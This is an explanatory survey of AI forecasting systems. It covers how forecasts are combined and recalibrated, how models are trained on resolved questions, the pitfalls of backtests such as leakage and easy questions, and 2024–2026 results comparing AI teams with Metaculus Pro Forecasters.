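A language model may give different probabilities when asked the same question twice. Halawi and colleagues collect six forecasts, three from GPT-4 with different prompts and three from their fine-tuned version, and combine them with a trimmed mean, which reduces the influence of outliers. The simplest trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. If the six forecasts for Starship were 55%, 76%, 79%, 81%, 84% and 95%, the result would be 80%. Alur and colleagues instead use a supervising agent to reconcile differing forecasts.

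Averaging forecasts reduces random errors but leaves the errors they all share. If the errors of six equally good forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts the variance of the error by only 17%. With a correlation of 0.2, it cuts the variance by 67%. Six runs of one model on the same articles are probably closer to the first case, which is a reason to combine different models.

A team of AI forecasters also needs good members. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compares such teams with Metaculus's Pro Forecasters. A team of the ten best AI forecasters scored 0.26 points per question below the Pros, while a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points below.

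### Recalibration by Platt scaling

Many systems adjust the combined forecast before they publish it. The usual method is Platt scaling, which works on the log-odds of the probability:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b$$

Here *p* is the original forecast and *p′* the adjusted one. Developers choose the *a* and *b* that would have given the best scores on past questions. Forecasts move away from 50% if *a* is above 1 and toward 50% if it is below 1. The number *b* corrects a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low.

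Suppose past questions give *a* = 1.3 and *b* = 0. The forecast of 0.80 for Starship has log-odds of ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.386. Multiplying by 1.3 gives 1.802, and converting back to a probability gives about 0.86. By the same rule, 0.20 becomes about 0.14 and 0.50 doesn't change.

Systems need this partly because language models tend to avoid extreme probabilities. Halawi and colleagues' system rarely gave very low probabilities, so it did worse than the human crowd on questions where the crowd was nearly certain. The researchers suspected that safety training had made the model too cautious.

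Averaging can also make forecasts too cautious. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that justifies 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone with both pieces should multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or about 94%, but the average of the two forecasts is 80%. If both forecasters had read the same article, 80% would be right, so the best correction to the average depends on how much evidence the forecasts share.

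The benefits of recalibration are usually modest. If events that a system puts at 80% happen 86% of the time, correcting those forecasts to 86% improves their average Brier score by 0.06², or 0.0036. When Metaculus applied Platt scaling to forecasts that AI systems had made in the first half of 2025, the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016. Halawi and colleagues tried two other standard recalibration methods and found no benefit, because their system was already well calibrated overall. Platt scaling with a positive *a* keeps forecasts in the same order, so it cannot help a system tell likely events from unlikely ones.

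### What successful entrants have in common

Metaculus runs regular tournaments for AI forecasters, which it calls bots, and surveys the people who build them. Its clearest finding is that bots using one of the newest language models with a simple prompt could place in the top five in the first four tournaments. Metaculus also ran its own bots with the same prompt and different models, so its evidence on model choice is closer to an experiment than the rest of its evidence.

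By the fall of 2025, 34 of the 39 builders who answered the survey were using a leading model, so differences between scaffolds became easier to see. The top five bots with elaborate scaffolds beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question on Metaculus's peer score, which compares a forecast with those of the other entrants. Metaculus equated this advantage to about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Choosing the top five after the tournament probably exaggerates the advantage, since some of them will have been lucky. In November 2026, Alexander estimated that general models were about six months behind specialized forecasters.

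The surveys also covered particular techniques. The table shows how strongly four of them correlated with bots' scores in two tournaments. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Technique | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using more research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Capping extreme probabilities | 0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | 0.38 (prize winners only) | 0.02 |
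| Combining several forecasts | 86% of winners did this | −0.19 |

Most of the links that the fall survey found between a bot's features and its performance did not reappear in the spring. The spring analysis covered at most 42 bots and tested 33 features. Four features looked significant at the usual 5% level, where one or two would be expected by chance alone, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

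These are mostly correlations, and they don't show that a technique improves forecasts. A builder who uses four news services may also spend more time fixing bugs. A technique that nearly everyone uses can be essential without explaining why some systems beat others, which may be why combining forecasts showed no benefit in the spring. The reasoning about errors therefore supports combining forecasts more strongly than the surveys do.

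Capping a bot's forecasts can limit the damage from overconfident mistakes. A bot that mistakes an open question for a settled one might answer 99.9%, which gives a log score of −6.9 if it is wrong. A cap at 97% raises that score to −3.5 and lowers the score by only about 0.03 each time the bot is right. Whether the cap improves the average score depends on how often the bot makes such mistakes, and better bots should make fewer.

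### Learning from outcomes

Training, unlike scaffolding, changes the language model itself. Halawi and colleagues generated 73,632 written forecasts on old questions, selected 13,253 that had beaten the human crowd, and trained GPT-4 to imitate the most recent 6,000. To reduce the number of forecasts that beat the crowd only because they were overconfident and lucky, they threw out any that were more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's.

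Newer projects mostly use reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same question several times, and a program scores each forecast against the outcome. The program then adjusts the model to make the reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely. The model doesn't need human forecasts to imitate. Because the events are already over, it also gets no reward for influencing them, which is one requirement of Bengio's safety case for a predictor.

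Mantic, a forecasting startup, has published two such projects with Thinking Machines Lab, whose training service it used. In the first, *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026), Mantic trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b only to make predictions, using research that other agents had gathered. The training used about 10,000 questions that asked whether an event would happen by a given date. The model's score on a Metaculus question set rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. This matched the best general models of the time. The model was also one of the two most valuable members of the best combination of models, because its errors differed from the others'.

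The second project, *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent* (November 2026), trained a model called Inkling 2 Small to do the research as well. This required many more questions than forecasting sites could supply. About 848,000 numerical questions resolved on three large platforms in 2026, but only 3,900 were left after Mantic removed duplicates, low-quality questions, and questions on subjects such as sports and cryptocurrency prices. Mantic therefore used language models to write 45,000 questions from news reports. One question was how many ships Japan's foreign ministry would report as still in the Persian Gulf at the end of June. Training on the generated questions also improved scores on questions from the public platforms, so the model had learned more than patterns specific to the generated questions.

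The model must not find the answer while researching an old question, so its tools return only information that was available on the forecast date. Mantic keeps its own copy of Wikipedia's complete revision history, so the model can search the encyclopedia as it stood on any past day. Mantic stores news and economic data in the same way. If the training run had relied on outside services, their usage limits would have made it take about nine years.

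### Why a single outcome is a poor teacher

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts on average, but a model has to learn from individual outcomes. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecast is 80% while another is 99%. The 99% forecast scores better four times out of five. When the event doesn't happen, its log score is −4.605, compared with −1.609 for the 80% forecast. On average, the 99% forecast scores −0.93 and the 80% forecast scores −0.50.

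Mantic simulated the same problem with a numerical quantity. The overconfident forecast beat the correct one in 60% of 250 simulated outcomes, but its average log score was 1.16 nats worse (a nat is the unit of a log score that uses natural logarithms). Training on enough questions would favor the correct forecast because its average score is better, but with limited data, the overconfident forecast's frequent small wins can teach a model to be overconfident.

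Mantic's answer was to add a second opinion to the reward. A group of leading models forecasts the same question, and their combined forecast, *q*, serves as a reference. One can write the reward as

$$r=\lambda\ln p(y)+(1-\lambda)\sum_{y'}q(y')\ln p(y')$$

where *p* is the forecast of the model in training, *y* is what happened, and λ sets how much the real outcome counts. The first term is the ordinary log score. The second is the log score the forecast would get on average if the reference were right, and it doesn't depend on luck.

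With a reference of 75% and λ = 0.5, the honest forecast from the same example now scores −0.40 when the event happens, and the overconfident one scores −0.58. Previously, the overconfident forecast scored higher on that outcome.

This method biases the model's forecasts, because the forecast with the best expected reward is now λ*P* + (1 − λ)*q*, a blend of the true probability *P* and the reference *q*. In the example, the blend is 77.5% when the true probability is 80%. If the reference were badly wrong, at 40%, the blend would be 60%. The method therefore reduces noise but adds some bias, which stays small when the reference is strong. It also pulls the model toward the errors of the models that supply the reference, which could make its forecasts less useful when combined with theirs.

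On 200 new numerical questions, the trained model was roughly as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its medium setting, and each forecast cost one-fifteenth as much. At that price, Mantic could make 100,000 forecasts about large American companies.

### Other ways to train a forecaster

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets more training from each event by having a model forecast it on several dates. On each date the model searches the news available by then, gives probabilities and receives a Brier score as its reward. This turned 1,028 prediction-market events into 3,965 exercises and worked better than using one date per event. When the researchers gave one model the evidence that another had gathered, they found that training had improved both how the model chose evidence and how it used it.

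They also found a fault in GRPO, a common training method. GRPO compares the rewards of several attempts at a question, then divides the differences by their standard deviation so that every question has a similar influence. This division distorts probabilities. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model's forecasts vary slightly around 80%. The differences between their Brier scores are four times as large when the event doesn't happen as when it does, which makes up for that outcome being rarer. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this compensation, and by the paper's formula training then pushes the model toward 94%. In the experiments, leaving out the division gave better probabilities but made little difference to how often the model's favorite answer was right, so a developer who checked only the share of correct answers would have missed the problem.

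AlphaBet used questions and news from Forecast-Dojo, which replays 1,568 past events with 18.8 million dated articles. In Forecast-Dojo's own, simpler training experiment, a model learned to imitate recorded research and forecasts. Earlier, in *Outcome-based reinforcement learning to predict the future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to forecast from evidence it had not gathered itself. They added machine-written questions to the training data and used the median of several forecasts as the final prediction.

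| Project | What the model learned | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaBet | Research and forecasting on several dates | Brier score on Forecast-Dojo: 0.731 before training, 0.626 after. On FutureX, a second benchmark: 0.612 before, 0.528 after |
| Forecast-Dojo | Imitation of recorded research and forecasts | Better Brier score and accuracy than the untrained model |
| Turtel and colleagues | Forecasting from supplied evidence | Accuracy comparable to OpenAI's o1, better calibration, and a return above 10% in simulated betting |

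AlphaBet's gain on Forecast-Dojo looks large partly because the model forecast so poorly before training. It scored 0.731, only slightly better than the 0.771 it would have scored by giving every answer the same probability. The betting result is harder to interpret, because simulated bets do not move prices as real ones can, and a few long shots can account for much of a return.

The projects differ too much in their questions and starting models to show which method is best, but they all report that training can make a fairly small model competitive with much larger ones. *Curating the Future* (2026) reports the same for a model with only eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. None of these projects trained the strongest commercial models in this way, so their results don't show how much those models would gain.

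## How forecasting skill is tested and what can spoil the test

Many published scores for AI forecasters come from backtests, which use questions whose outcomes people already know. The developer picks a past date, tries to limit the system to information from before that date, asks about later events and scores the answers at once. In a live test, the system forecasts events that haven't happened yet, so no one can score the forecasts until the outcomes are known.

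A live test is much stronger evidence of skill than a backtest because the outcome doesn't exist yet and so can't leak. But it is slow, and it can't be repeated exactly because the news on the web keeps changing. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between clean results and practical ones. A backtest can compare two versions of a system in an afternoon, and if both have the same leaks, the comparison may still be useful. Using a backtest to compare machines with people is riskier because the people usually made their forecasts before the event, so any leak helps only the machine.

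### Why a score depends on the questions

A good Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy, such as whether skies over the Sahara will be clear. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) found that the models of the time tended to guess that events wouldn't happen, which is usually right but takes little skill.

Averaging over mixed questions causes another problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test in which half the events have a 5% chance of happening and half have a 50% chance.

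| Forecaster | Rare events | Even-chance events | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the base rate for everything | 0.0475 | 0.25 | 0.149 |
| Perfect on rare events only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Moderately skilled on even-chance events only | 0.0475 | 0.15 | 0.099 |

A forecaster who predicts every rare disaster can get a worse overall score than one who is moderately good at predicting close elections. Someone who cares mainly about disasters should therefore score those questions separately.

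The simplest way to account for differences in question difficulty is to give every forecaster the same questions, but that isn't always possible. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collected its superforecasters' answers in July 2024. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges that the newest models have answered none of the same questions, so the comparison depends on adjusting for question difficulty.

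Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so a contract that pays $1 and costs 70 cents implies a chance of about 70%. ForecastBench uses the squared error of the market's probability as a measure of a market question's difficulty. It subtracts this from the forecaster's squared error, so a negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. If the market gave 70% to an event that happened, its error was 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% has an error of 0.04 and an adjusted score of −0.05.

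This works well if a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, but it differs slightly. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an August 2026 analysis of ForecastBench, found that when the market's error rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.07, so harder questions make most entrants look better relative to the market. Correcting for this changed the superforecasters' adjusted score by only 0.0006. Their published rating also fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although they had made no new forecasts, because the rating formula includes the average difficulty of all the questions, which had risen.

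### Outcomes learned in training

A language model's training data may include the outcome of the event it is asked to forecast. Testers therefore try to use events after the model's published knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data supposedly end, but that date is only a rough guide. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to November 15, although this may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a possible meeting in October. It is safer to use events after the model's release date, provided that the developer hasn't added later news to the model's standing instructions.

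The newest models have the latest training cutoffs, so few resolved questions are left to test them on. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after an earlier date only partly solves this problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 Metaculus questions, of which 201 resolved before every model's cutoff and 276 after. The models were told to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the instruction had fully worked, they should have done about equally well on both groups, but it removed only 48% of the difference in Brier scores. It removed 91% for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training data contain so much about elections and wars.

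Reading the models' explanations didn't expose the problem, because about 98% of them contained no reference to later events. The models trained specifically for reasoning made the fewest such references but had the largest remaining gaps.

The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions from after both models' training data ended, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1. This is only one pair of models, but DeepSeek's advantage on the late-2024 questions is hard to explain without leakage.

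Chi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 without a search tool answered 69.2% of their questions correctly, but only 52.7% once they removed questions that might have opened before the model's cutoff. Part of the drop may be because the remaining questions were harder.

### Search results written after the event

A model that did not learn an outcome in training can still find it by accident when it searches the web. When Paleka and colleagues limited a search to January through September 2024, it returned a page dated January 14 that highlighted Nihon Hidankyo's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Date limits can fail because publishers often update a page without changing its date, and old articles can carry new sidebars, advertisements and comments.

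The order of search results can leak later information even when the articles are correctly dated. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. A private archive of old pages, like the one Mantic built, keeps out later edits, but the ranking can still leak information unless the search method is equally old or only matches words.

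### Questions that exist because something happened

Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a tester used the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if she had died. A system that knows the date of the test can therefore work out the answer without knowing anything about her health.

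Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had this fault. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which nobody could have settled by January 2024 unless the war had already started. The remedy is to include a question only if every possible answer could have been known by the date of the test.

Questions written from news reports have a related bias, because reporters mostly cover things that happen. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask that beforehand, so the answer is probably yes. Weak classifiers could get more than 80% of this dataset's yes-or-no questions right by exploiting such shortcuts. Mantic's machine-written training questions could have the same bias.

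### Too few questions

When a test has few questions, luck can outweigh skill. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster with a lot of random noise in its probabilities beats a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

A fair comparison of two forecasters may need hundreds of questions. Suppose the difference between their Brier scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 50 questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.2/√50, or 0.028. That is larger than a true gap of 0.02, which is itself large by the standards of this field. With 400 questions, the standard error falls to 0.01, half the size of the gap, and it becomes possible to begin to detect the difference.

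A small test can also make unequal forecasters look equal. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* criticizes a 2024 paper by Schoenegger and colleagues that compared a group of language models with a human crowd on 31 questions. The paper treated two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. The human crowd scored 0.19, so by that standard it would count as equivalent to someone who answered 50% to every question, which gives a score of 0.25.

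A large number of questions can be misleading when many depend on the same event. Suppose every answer in a contest depends on an evenly balanced presidential election. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and scores 0.25. A gambler picks a winner and gives 90% to everything that would follow, which scores 0.01 half the time and 0.81 the other half. The gambler's average score is worse, at 0.41, but the gambler has an even chance of winning the contest. If many systems enter, the top one has probably been lucky, even without deliberate gambling. Testing the same system over several separate periods helps correct for this luck.

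### The 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a forecaster called FiveThirtyNine, which combined GPT-4o with a search tool and a long prompt. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) called it superhuman because it matched the Metaculus crowd, which is better than most individuals. They reported an accuracy of 87.7% (±1.4 points) in a backtest on 177 questions, against the crowd's 87.0%. Their technical report gave Brier scores of 0.0934 for FiveThirtyNine and 0.0952 for the crowd.

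That lead of 0.0018 appeared only after Platt scaling. The unadjusted forecasts scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. FutureSearch, which sells forecasting systems and disclosed that interest, suggested that a fair test would apply the same adjustment to the human forecasts. The crowd's score might well have improved, since averaging tends to make forecasts too cautious.

Leakage was the more serious objection. In *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion on LessWrong, a reader tried one of the announcement's examples, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. With the search limited to dates before October 2023, the first result was an article dated August 2022 that included updates from April 19, 2024. The system's code looked for the dates of updates, and a filter discarded articles that obviously contained later information. Its developers said they had been more careful than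 critics assumed. But GPT-4o could also name the person who became Speaker of the House in late October 2023, after its supposed cutoff, and that was one of the Metaculus questions.

Danny Halawi, the lead author of the 2024 system described earlier, then ran FiveThirtyNine's code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. It scored 0.195 and the crowd scored 0.141. Halawi posted this informally, and one commenter wanted someone else to check it. Still, the deficit is thirty times the original lead, and it puts the system about halfway between the crowd and a person who always says 50%. The evidence didn't support the claim that the system was "superhuman", and it probably didn't support parity with the crowd either.

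### The AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues, at the investment firm Bridgewater, made a similar claim in November 2025 and checked it far more thoroughly. In a backtest on ForecastBench questions, their AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.1076 and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.1110, a difference that could be due to chance. Their system stayed ahead even when they recalibrated the superforecasters' forecasts using the adjustment that favored the humans most.

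Alur and colleagues measured leakage by having a language model inspect the search results and then checking 502 of its verdicts by hand. They estimated that 1.65% of results contained information from after the search's cutoff date. One search with a cutoff of July 2024 returned a company's share price from July 2025 because the web page had a live price display. Removing every flagged result changed the system's score, before final adjustments, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Assuming the system had no skill on the most suspicious questions raised the score only to 0.1166. These small changes are reassuring but not conclusive, because the inspecting model missed 9 of the 25 real leaks in the hand-checked sample.

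The same audit found a much worse case. When the researchers tried different language models in their system, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored best by a wide margin, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have chosen it. But its news searches also leaked the most, with 17% of them leaking and 57% of the questions affected.

The live test used markets that were open in mid-August 2025, with prediction-market sites blocked. On the 64 that closed by August 26, the system scored 0.1002 and the market price scored 0.1111. With so few questions, Alur and colleagues couldn't statistically distinguish the two. The test also covered only events that resolved within days and compared the system with a market rather than with superforecasters. It does show that the system had real skill, since without its search tool it scored 0.3609, worse than answering 50% every time.

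On a larger backtest of 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, the system scored 0.1258, worse than the market price's 0.1106 (lower is better). The 2025 evidence therefore made parity with superforecasters plausible but not certain. Parity on short-range questions has become more believable since the summer of 2026, when the best AI forecasters nearly tied Metaculus's live comparison.

### Copying the market price

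A system that is given a market price can score well by repeating it. ForecastBench puts a recent price in the prompt for each market question. Alur and colleagues report that the best earlier language model on one set of these questions scored 0.109 when given the price, which is worse than the 0.096 for the price alone (lower is better).

Copying a good market price is a sensible way to get an accurate answer. But a test that rewards copying is a poor measure of how a system would do where no market exists, as with most questions a health agency or a company might ask. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest giving every system the market price and measuring how much its forecasts improve on that price.

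Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entrants with the market, each on at least 50 resolved market questions. It subtracted the market's error from each entrant's, then resampled the questions 2,000 times to see how much of the difference could be luck. Of the 527 entrants, 442 were reliably worse than the market, and none was reliably better after a correction for running 527 tests.

The correction is necessary because about 90 entrants performed so close to the market that they might have been no better or worse than it. Chance alone would make about two of 90 such entrants look significantly better, and two did: an AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median. Dominus argues that these two deserve a more lenient test because other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters but weaker for Cassi, which had attracted attention by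 ranking highly on much the same data.

The analysis also has a flaw that affects its main finding. *The Copier Line* says that entrants forecast less accurately than the price they were shown, but its main test compared them with the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843. An entrant that copied the price in its prompt would therefore score about 0.008 worse than the later price, and with enough questions the test would count it as reliably worse than the market. Measured against the price in the prompt, 204 of the 273 entrants on the public leaderboard did no better than a copier, and the other quarter did at least slightly better. Nobody has tested how many of those were lucky. The results still support a weaker finding, that most entrants do not improve on the price and no AI system has clearly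 shown that it can beat an up-to-date one.

A forecaster can match the market without copying it, because half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, where any competent forecaster would agree with the market. Better evidence of copying comes from ForecastBench's own models, which answered the same questions with and without the price. On a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 50, they typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9.

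Market prices are hard to beat, but some forecasts are more accurate. On the 57 resolved market questions that superforecasters answered in 2024, their median forecast scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003 (lower is better). The superforecasters had seen an earlier market price, so they started from the market's forecast and improved on it. Fifty-seven questions from a single date are too few to show how large their advantage is. Alur and colleagues also found that although their system was less accurate than heavily traded markets, a weighted average of the two scored 0.106, better than the market's 0.111, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the market prices did not.

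### Consistency checks

Some forecasting mistakes can be found before the outcome is known, because the probabilities contradict each other. The probabilities that an event will happen and that it won't must add up to 1, and so must the chances of five candidates if exactly one of them will win. An event also can't be less likely to happen by 2040 than by 2030. FiveThirtyNine failed this last check when a LessWrong commenter asked about Iran getting a nuclear weapon. It gave a 35% chance of this happening before 2030 and a 30% chance before 2040.

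Consistency checks are especially useful for distant questions, such as whether colds will halve by 2040. Failing them proves that at least one of a forecaster's probabilities is wrong, but passing them doesn't show that the forecaster is accurate. Someone who gives every event 50% and its opposite 50% would pass without knowing anything about the events.

Forcing forecasts to be consistent doesn't necessarily make each one more accurate. Suppose a system gives an event a 90% chance and its opposite 40%. The smallest correction takes 15 points off each, giving 75% and 25%. This always improves the pair's combined Brier score, in this case by 0.045. But if the event happens, the error on the original question rises from 0.01 to 0.0625, because the correction adjusts both forecasts equally, regardless of which was better.

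In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) generated related questions for each forecasting question, such as its opposite, and had a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 answer them all separately. They then trained a small language model to read the answers and the forecaster's reasoning together and revise the probabilities. The table shows the change in errors on questions from May to July 2026.

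| Method | Brier score | Violations of "must add up to 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Revision using the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest correction that makes forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| Asking an untrained model to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |

For an event and its opposite alone, the revision cut the inconsistency by 89%. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score shrank to 2.7%, so most of the benefit came from evidence the system had found while answering one question and overlooked in another. The backtest relied on a search provider's date filter, so information from after the forecast date may have leaked in and helped. However, the ten-forecast average drew on the same kind of searches and gained less.

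Simulated worlds offer another way to test forecasters without waiting for real events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) runs a simulation up to a certain point, describes its state in a report and asks a model what will happen next. No model can have read about the outcome. Testers can also compare a forecast with an estimate of the true probability, which can't be observed in the real world, and can see what would have happened both with and without an intervention. It is unclear whether skill in a simulated world carries over to the real one. So far the evidence is a single case study, in which a mistake that models made in the simulations also appeared when they forecast historical measles cases.

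## How well current AI systems forecast events

On questions about the next few months, the best AI forecasters of 2026 are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Either group could be slightly more accurate, but any difference is too small for the live tests to detect.

Most of the evidence comes from three public competitions. Metaculus runs two of them. FutureEval is a tournament for AI forecasters that includes a comparison with people, and the Metaculus Cup is open to both people and machines. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the third, ForecastBench.

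### How FutureEval compares machines with people

Anyone can enter an AI forecaster in FutureEval, for which Metaculus offers $175,000 a year in prizes (*FutureEval*, 2026). Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the spring 2026 season had 173 entrants and 297 scored questions. The questions, which all resolved by the end of May, included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15.

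Ten Pro Forecasters answered 99 questions, a random third of the total. They had three days for each one and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The AI forecasters answered during the last 90 minutes of those three days, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from them.

Metaculus then combined each group into a team. On a yes-or-no question, a team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities. The AI team was the ten entrants with the best scores on the questions that the Pros did not answer. Picking the best ten on the 99 shared questions would have favored entrants that happened to be lucky on them.

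Metaculus bases its scores on the log score. The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question:

$$\text{peer}_i = 100\left(\ln p_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\ln p_j\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of forecasters and *p* is the probability each one gave to what happened (or the probability density, if the answer is a number). Suppose three people gave an event 80%, 60% and 40%, and it happened. Their peer scores are 49, 6 and −55. The scores always add to zero, so a hard question doesn't lower the average. But a peer score depends on who else entered, so 15 points against strong forecasters is a better result than 15 against weak ones.

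To compare the two teams, Metaculus uses a head-to-head score:

$$h = 100\ln\frac{p_{\text{AI}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}$$

If the AI team gave a 60% probability to the outcome that occurred and the Pros gave it 66%, the AI team scores −9.5. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

### From a clear gap to a near tie

The table shows the AI team's average head-to-head score in each season that included the Pros. The summer interval is an approximation calculated from the p-value of 0.935 in Wilson's summer results.

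| Season | AI team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

A score of −20.03 means that the AI team typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less.

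The first four seasons show no clear trend. The intervals are so wide that, as Metaculus points out, the AI team's true level could have been −15 throughout. Most of the gap then disappeared between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Metaculus did not compare AI forecasters with the Pros between those dates, so nobody knows whether the improvement was sudden or gradual.

The summer score looks better than the spring one, but it is less precise, and Wilson found that a change this small could easily be luck (p = 0.784). The summer result is therefore weak evidence of progress since spring, though it makes it less likely that the near tie in spring was a fluke.

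Individually, the Pros still did better than the AI forecasters. Nine of the ten Pros beat every AI entrant in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer. An AI team could nearly tie with the Pro team even though its members trailed the Pros, probably because combining forecasts helped the AI forecasters more. Each Pro could learn from the other nine before giving a final answer, while the AI forecasters worked separately and so had more to gain from a median. In spring, the top-ranked AI forecaster alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while AI teams of two to ten members scored around −2.

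The individual ranking also uses total points, which penalizes entrants for missing questions. Preseen-Chestnut, one of Preseen's two entrants, averaged 23.2 points per question in spring, which would have put it fifth among all the people and machines. It came fifteenth because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions.

The spring teams also made different kinds of forecasts, though their average scores were close. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the AI team won many of its questions by larger margins. If the teams had been equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would happen about once in a hundred seasons.

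The AI team scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but beat the Pros by 3.47 points on numerical questions, where it had trailed by 23.2 points a year earlier. These figures come from very few questions, including only nine multiple-choice ones. Metaculus's software also rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability within the expected range, so AI forecasters are not penalized for their worst numerical mistakes.

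### What "statistical parity" means

A test may show no significant difference between two forecasters either because they are equally good or because it has too few questions. A test with only three questions would usually fail to distinguish a superforecaster from someone who always says 50%.

The confidence interval for the spring difference ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros could plausibly have been better by almost 5 points, or the AI team by more than 2. If the Pros gave the actual outcome a probability of 70%, that range corresponds to an AI forecast between 66.7% and 71.7%. The interval rules out a gap as large as the 20 points of 2025, but a smaller gap remains possible, and Metaculus warns against calling the result a tie.

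To show that two forecasters are equal for practical purposes, a tester has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that limit. The spring result would pass with a limit of 5 points and fail with a limit of 2. Scores varied so much between questions that Metaculus would need nearly 1,300 questions, instead of 99, to measure the average difference to within 1 point. Combining the spring and summer seasons helps only a little, giving an average difference of about −1.0 with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1.

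Differences of this size may not matter much to users. In *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus estimated that the leading general models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the 4.87-point gap, even if real, would equal only five or six months of progress.

The Pros also use language models. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved forecasting accuracy by 24 to 28%. FutureEval therefore compares AI systems working alone to experts who may have had AI help, which makes the near tie more impressive.

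### Specialized systems and simple prompts

The near tie applies to a team of the best AI forecasters, most of them specialized systems, so it doesn't show that anyone can get equally good forecasts by asking a chatbot.

To measure general models separately, Metaculus entered 65 simple AI forecasters of its own in the spring tournament. Most of them search the news, answer the same prompt five times, and combine the answers. In the prompt, which is about 30 lines long, Metaculus asks the model to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome could come about. Metaculus also reminds the model that the world usually changes slowly.

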